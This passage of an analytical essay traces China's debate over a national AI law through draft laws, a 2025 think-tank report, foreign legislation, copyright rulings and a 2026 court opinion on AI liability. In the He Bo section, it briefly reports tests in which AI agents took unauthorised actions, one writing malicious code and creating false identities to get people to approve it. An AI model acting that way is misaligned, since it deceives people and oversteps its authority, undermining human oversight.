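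The drafters relaxed that last rule in version 2.0, published in April 2024. According to Zhou Hui's *人工智能法的立法架构* (2024), services off the list need filing only above a certain number of users, and research off the list needs none. Zhou favors a list because vague risk grades raise companies' compliance costs and make it hard for them to plan, whereas with a list they know in advance whether they need permission. Zhou also wants one lead authority, so that companies don't answer to several regulators for the same thing.

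Zhang Linghan (2024) defends the Scholars' Draft in *如何以"善治"促"善智"*, arguing that it puts heavy duties on a few systems and spares the rest. Regulators could revise how systems are graded as technology changes. Developers wouldn't have to wait for a permit under the AI law, although laws for particular fields could still require one. The draft excludes scientific research altogether, in line with the exemption in the Interim Measures.

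The two drafts set very different rules for software that helps decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Under the Scholars' Draft, it would almost certainly count as critical, because it affects people's lives. Its maker could launch it after a risk assessment, then register and take on the extra duties once the regulator had classified it. Under the Model Law, the maker would need a permit before starting development if the software were on the law's list of AI that needs one. If it weren't, it might have too few users to require even filing. The number of users is a poor measure of physical danger, though it is a reasonable measure of influence over public opinion, which the CAC's filing system was built to address.

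Zhou's argument from certainty depends on the list, which the Model Law leaves the AI authority to write and update. Companies under the Scholars' Draft face similar doubt about what counts as critical, but they risk less, because a wrong guess doesn't leave them developing a product without a permit. The Scholars' Draft seems better for most products, but the Model Law has the stronger case where a single failure could be catastrophic, because requiring a permit lets the state refuse before anyone is harmed.

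The Scholars' Draft excludes free, open-source AI from the law entirely. This is a serious gap, because the developer of a foundation model powerful enough to be critical could avoid every extra duty by making the model free and open-source. The Model Law would only reduce or waive liability for such AI under certain conditions.

Cheng's essay is closest to the Scholars' Draft, which already contains versions of the essay's proposals on scope, industrial support, training data, liability and coordination. The essay goes further for small firms by proposing simpler filing, which the draft does not offer, though it does promise them computing power and public data. On copyright, Zhou's group wants fair use together with statutory licences, which allow use without permission but normally require payment. The newspaper in the example could then receive a fee, but it couldn't refuse the use of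 its work.

### The foreign examples since 2024

Three of Cheng's six proposals draw on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Cheng cited the order for requiring disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4, directing government help to small firms and creating a White House AI council. Kawashima notes that President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation removed the American example of graded duties but strengthened Cheng's argument about competition, because American developers no longer had a federal obligation that Chinese developers might otherwise have been asked to match.

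Cheng was right that most duties in the EU's AI Act fall on high-risk systems, with special attention to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The European example gives less support to the copyright proposal, because the rule Cheng cites allows companies in a sandbox to reuse personal data, which is a matter of privacy. Cheng also overstated Japanese law in writing that Japan had freed training data from copyright restrictions. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act withholds its copyright exception where a use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Japan's rule is closer to Cheng's own test than the essay suggests.

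Cheng wrote that US case law tended to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, but named no case. The main rulings came later and were split. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used the case summaries of the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it didn't overturn the California rulings. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books.

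The split follows the hard points in the newspaper example. A company that used the archive to build a competing news service would be in a similar position to ROSS, while the maker of a general chatbot could cite the California rulings. Neither could rely on fair use to excuse a pirated copy of the archive.

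## 2025 and 2026: narrow rules first, and the return of a national AI law

Neither of the scholars' drafts had become law by the end of 2025. Regulators had kept issuing rules for single uses of AI, and the centre reviewed them in its annual internet law report, which CAICT published that December. Because the preface names the centre as the author, the report is the clearest record of the centre's position on AI. It recommended more of these narrow rules and further study of a national law. Five months later, the State Council promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law.

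### The centre's account of 2025

The report opens with a review of Chinese internet law since 2021, then covers China in 2025, foreign law in 2025 and the outlook for 2026. AI comes first in the foreign chapter and the outlook, whereas CAICT's 2018 white paper treated AI almost entirely as industrial policy.

An appendix lists 53 measures from 2025: four laws, three State Council regulations, seven departmental rules, 24 lower-ranking supporting documents and 15 drafts. Only two of the departmental rules are mainly about AI, one on facial recognition and one on weather forecasting. The measures on labelling AI-generated content, probably the year's most important AI rules, are among the supporting documents. Much of China's AI rulemaking thus ranks even lower than the Interim Measures.

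These rules are narrow but often quite specific. The labelling measures require both visible and hidden labels, and forbid anyone to remove them maliciously or supply tools for doing so. Under the facial recognition rules, a company can't make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. In late December the CAC published draft rules on services that imitate human conversation and companionship, and regulators had issued final rules by the following August.

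The most important change to higher-ranking legislation was a new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. It supports research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article leaves the details to later rules, and the centre calls it a "framework" provision.

The centre reports that 611 generative AI services had completed the official filing by 1 November 2025, and that another 306 applications or functions had registered. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, regulators took action against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The centre calls this positive progress, but the figures only measure regulators' activity. It doesn't report how many filings regulators rejected or whether harmful content became rarer. It also counts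 an MIIT notice about 20 devices, including smart speakers and door locks, as AI enforcement, without explaining what AI had to do with the violations.

In one court case, a company had trained a model on artists' drawings paired with pictures of real people, so that it could turn users' photos and videos into cartoons. A rival launched a similar effect using a model with a very similar structure and parameters. A Beijing district court found unfair competition, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment in March 2025. The centre presents it as China's first final ruling to protect a model's structure and parameters. The courts relied on competition law, so they didn't need a new AI statute.

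Copyright in AI output was less settled. Courts in Beijing, Jiangsu and elsewhere had accepted that AI-generated works can qualify for copyright, but in 2025 a court ruled against a claimant who had no record of the creative process.

### What the centre took from foreign law

The centre argues that governments moved in 2025 from containing AI's risks to competing for its benefits, and that laws stating principles or promoting the industry had become the main model. Japan's AI law of May 2025 fits this description well, since it sets up a strategy headquarters in the cabinet and has no penalties of its own. South Korea's law, due to take effect in 2026, combines promotion with regulation, and the government planned a grace period for fines.

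Some countries did move towards lighter laws, but the centre's own table of AI laws doesn't show that this had become the main model. Three of its eight entries, from Ireland, Poland and Spain, are bills to carry out the EU's AI Act. The AI Act itself and Brazil's bill both regulate by level of risk, and Italy's law adds criminal penalties for harmful AI-generated content.

The account of the AI Act focuses on how difficult it is to put into practice. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its rules on general-purpose models, governance and penalties followed in August. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July, two months late. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Nearly 50 European companies asked for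 a two-year pause, which the Commission rejected.

The centre's account ends with that refusal and leaves out the Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the rules on high-risk systems, which would have strengthened the centre's case that a detailed law is hard to implement on schedule. The centre also wrote that a duty to mark AI output in machine-readable form began in August 2025, but the Act set the start date as August 2026.

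In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July. New York's legislature passed a bill on the most advanced models in June, and California's did the same in September. The centre described American AI legislation as loud but taking small steps (声量大、步子小), and expected this piecemeal lawmaking to continue.

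### Advice on pace, and the official plans

For China, the centre advises lawmakers to control "the rhythm and progress" of legislation. It says they should first apply existing law properly. It also recommends studying a higher-ranking AI law alongside separate legislation on AI's inputs (data, algorithms and computing power) and on particular uses such as self-driving cars, digital assistants and human-like chatbots. The centre doesn't set a date for the higher-ranking law or say which body should draft it.

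It is more definite about data. In the short term, it recommends amending the Personal Information Protection Law to give companies more legal grounds for supplying data. It recommends amending the Copyright Law later, "when the time is ripe", to settle the legal status and ownership of AI-generated content.

The government's own wording changed several times between 2023 and 2026.

| Date | Source | Commitment |
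|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council plans | Prepare a draft AI law for the national legislature |
| 2025 | State Council and legislature's plans | Work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI |
| May 2026 | State Council plan | Speed up "comprehensive" legislation for AI's healthy development |
| May 2026 | Legislature's plan | Research and draft AI legislation, with review "depending on circumstances" |
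| July 2026 | State planning agency | Speed up the "AI Law" |
| November 2026 | State planning agency | Speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation |

The 2025 phrase was looser than the earlier one, because several narrow laws could have satisfied it. The word "comprehensive" in 2026 brought back the idea of a single statute. But the legislature's plan, which 陈磊 (2026) quotes in the Legal Daily interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, listed AI only among its reserve projects. The plan committed lawmakers to research and drafting but set no date for a first reading.

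The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has since made the most public promises. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi (蒋毅), promised on 31 July to speed up work on the AI Law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another official, Wang Ruomeng (王若蒙), promised a basic law together with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Safety standards would cover the whole life of an AI system. Wang also promised transition periods and sandboxes for individual industries, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

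No official draft accompanied any of these promises. 覃建行 (2026) noted in the Caixin report *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* on 4 November that China still had no dedicated national AI statute. Academics continued to write their own versions of an AI law, including one from Zhejiang University that came out in October.

The State Council's May plan and the centre's advice of five months earlier both set out a comprehensive law supported by separate legislation on inputs and uses. This match is closer than most in the centre's record. But the centre studies what officials are already planning, and it wrote its advice after both 2025 plans had listed AI legislation, so it may have been describing an approach that the drafters had already chosen. The centre also asked for "steady" progress, while the State Council asked for faster progress.

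### He Bo's case for small, fast and agile rules

He Bo, the centre's director, discussed these choices in an interview with Yuan and Zhao in August 2026. The interview came after Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during tests. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and created false online identities to persuade people to approve the code.

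He Bo argued that the basic legal framework already exists and that the hardest task is enforcing it, and did not conclude that China needed new law to deal with such agents. In He Bo's view, "many problems" would not arise if everyone followed the current rules, and companies may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. This position is reassuring to companies, but it depends on the existing rules covering the important risks. Most of those rules deal with content, data and services to the public, and they are less useful for an agent that deceives someone outside the company during an internal test.

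The case for "small, fast, agile" rules is based on the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, regulators can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so widely used that it is difficult to control. He Bo believes AI is close to the turning point between these stages.

A narrow departmental rule lets regulators act before the evidence is complete. They can write it quickly and correct it easily if they have misjudged the problem, while a detailed statute would commit them to their early guesses for longer. The approach works best when mistakes are reversible. Regulators can replace a badly designed label within a year, but they can't undo the damage if they issue a rule after a dangerous model has spread.

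He Bo acknowledges this pressure to act earlier, citing export controls that the US Commerce Department had recently placed on two of Anthropic's frontier models. He Bo argues that even a country that had long favoured innovation now intervenes much sooner, possibly at release, when a model could affect national security. The example shows that governments can act early without a comprehensive AI law. It is weaker support for narrow rules on consumer services, because export controls restrict who may obtain a model and do little to regulate its domestic use.

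He Bo treats the question of whether to pass a national AI law as settled, but when to pass it and what kind of law to write are still open. He Bo describes two options without choosing between them. A short law of principles would leave room for change, while a detailed one would try to answer every question now. The preference for adaptable rules suggests the shorter law, which Cheng Ying recommended in 2024.

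He Bo is clearer about copyright. The Interim Measures did not specify when training infringes copyright, and He Bo expects that the solution may eventually be to widen fair use by amending the Copyright Law. This goes further than the centre's 2025 report, whose proposed amendment concerned ownership of AI output. The legislature would have to approve either change.

### Two Ultraman rulings

He Bo also complains that Chinese courts have no uniform standard for AI cases. The interview's main example is a pair of rulings on images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The same company sued two AI platforms that could generate pictures of the character. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that one platform had directly infringed copyright. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the other had not infringed directly but was liable for helping users infringe.

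Under the Guangzhou approach, the company running the service is responsible for a picture because its own system produced it, whereas the Hangzhou approach treats the user as the main infringer. The company is still liable in Hangzhou if it should have noticed the infringement and failed to take reasonable steps, so a platform with good filters and a quick response to complaints has a much better defence there.

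The two cases differ more than the interview suggests. On the Hangzhou platform, users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to train small add-on models that other users could apply. The Guangzhou platform offered a more ordinary image generator. A court could reasonably blame users more in the first situation, so the two courts might rule the same way on identical facts. Still, a company whose service combines both features can't be sure which rule will apply.

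Although its ruling was the stricter one, the Guangzhou court warned against overburdening providers while the industry was young. This was consistent with the general policy of protecting rights without holding back development.

### Who has to prove fault

Claims are hard to prove in most AI disputes because the company holds the records. He Bo gives the example of a self-driving car crash, where the owner blames the system and the manufacturer blames the owner for not taking over. Few such disputes have reached judgment, which He Bo attributes to this difficulty. Lawyers and companies were discussing a reversed burden of proof, under which an AI provider would have to pay for the harm unless it showed that it was not at fault. He Bo reported the idea without endorsing it.

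A month later, the Supreme People's Court took a different course in its opinion of 7 September 2026, which has 24 articles on AI disputes. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮, 2026) explains the opinion in *规则转译*. Under Article 3, ordinary fault liability applies unless a law expressly provides for presumed fault or liability without fault. Courts should judge fault by factors such as the system's autonomy, its transparency and whether the company could have prevented the harm. Providers of medical and financial AI are expected to take greater care, but the burden of proof does not change.

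Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a shop owner has a conviction for fraud. If the burden of proof were reversed, the owner would show the false statement and the harm, and the company would have to prove it had taken proper care. Under the court's opinion, the owner must prove that the company was careless. The evidence is probably in the company's logs and test results, so the owner can ask the court to collect or preserve them. If the company withholds data without good reason, the court may presume the owner's claim about that evidence is true.

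The opinion therefore gives claimants some of the benefit of a reversed burden of proof, but only when a company withholds evidence. A company that discloses everything can still win if the logs don't show what went wrong. This is a real possibility with large models, because even their developers often can't explain their errors.

He Bo's self-driving example falls under product liability. The court treats such cars as products, so a claimant has to prove a defect rather than the manufacturer's carelessness. The fault rule mainly affects chatbots and other services that produce information. The EU had also struggled with AI liability. According to the centre's 2025 report, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive that February, partly because the directive's procedural rules might add needless complexity.

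The opinion also adapts the "notice and takedown" rule to generated content. A rights holder no longer has to supply a web address for material that doesn't exist until a user asks for it, and a provider can respond by blocking the relevant prompts. The court set no general rule on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, so judges will continue to decide that case by case, and He Bo's main copyright question remains open.

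### When to write the national law

Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋), a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, holds a similar view to He Bo's on timing. In the Legal Daily interview, which China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) presented in English, Zhi favours rules for separate fields first and a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argues that AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them could be too vague to help. Court cases and local laws can provide experience in the meantime.

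Zhi thinks a national AI law should wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how existing regulation works in practice. None of these conditions has a clear test, and the first might never be met because AI keeps changing. Yet Zhi also wants algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments moved from departmental rules into higher-ranking law within three to five years, which would create a large part of an AI law even if it had a different title.

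Dai Xin (戴昕), vice-dean of Peking University Law School, focuses more on what the law should contain. Dai thinks it should identify the social values and interests that everyone in the AI industry must consider, and establish who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Such a law could come sooner than the one Zhi describes, because lawmakers can allocate powers among regulators without first predicting what AI will do. It would also address the growing number of regulators and procedures, which narrow rules tend to make worse because each new rule adds another set.

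In a recent speech, Li Shuguang (李曙光), dean of Tianjin University's law school, urged lawmakers to speed up work on a "Basic AI Law". 陈彬 (2026) reported the speech for China Science Daily in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*. Li argues that AI has begun to act in the world as well as process information. Agents that make transactions need an identity, someone's authorization, records of what they do and a means of control. This is a stronger argument for urgency than AI's general importance, because an agent can operate across several industries at once, while narrow rules usually cover only one.

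Local governments are supplying some of the experience that Zhi wants. *AI立法地方探路* (张舒宁, 张璇 and 李晓玲, 2026), an article in the magazine Outlook Weekly, describes eight provincial and city AI bills in progress. Jiangsu's bill would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance when an affected person asks. Hangzhou's is meant to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. Nanjing's and Hangzhou's bills would allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are still uncertain.

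The experts and local officials the magazine interviewed still want faster national legislation on liability, citizens' rights and intellectual property. Local bills can't settle these matters for the whole country, and under China's Legislation Law neither local bills nor departmental rules can set the basic rules of civil law, which require a national statute. "Small, fast, agile" rulemaking therefore can't resolve the problems He Bo finds hardest, fair use and responsibility for harm. The legislature could deal with them by amending the Copyright Law and the Civil Code, without waiting for agreement on a comprehensive AI law.
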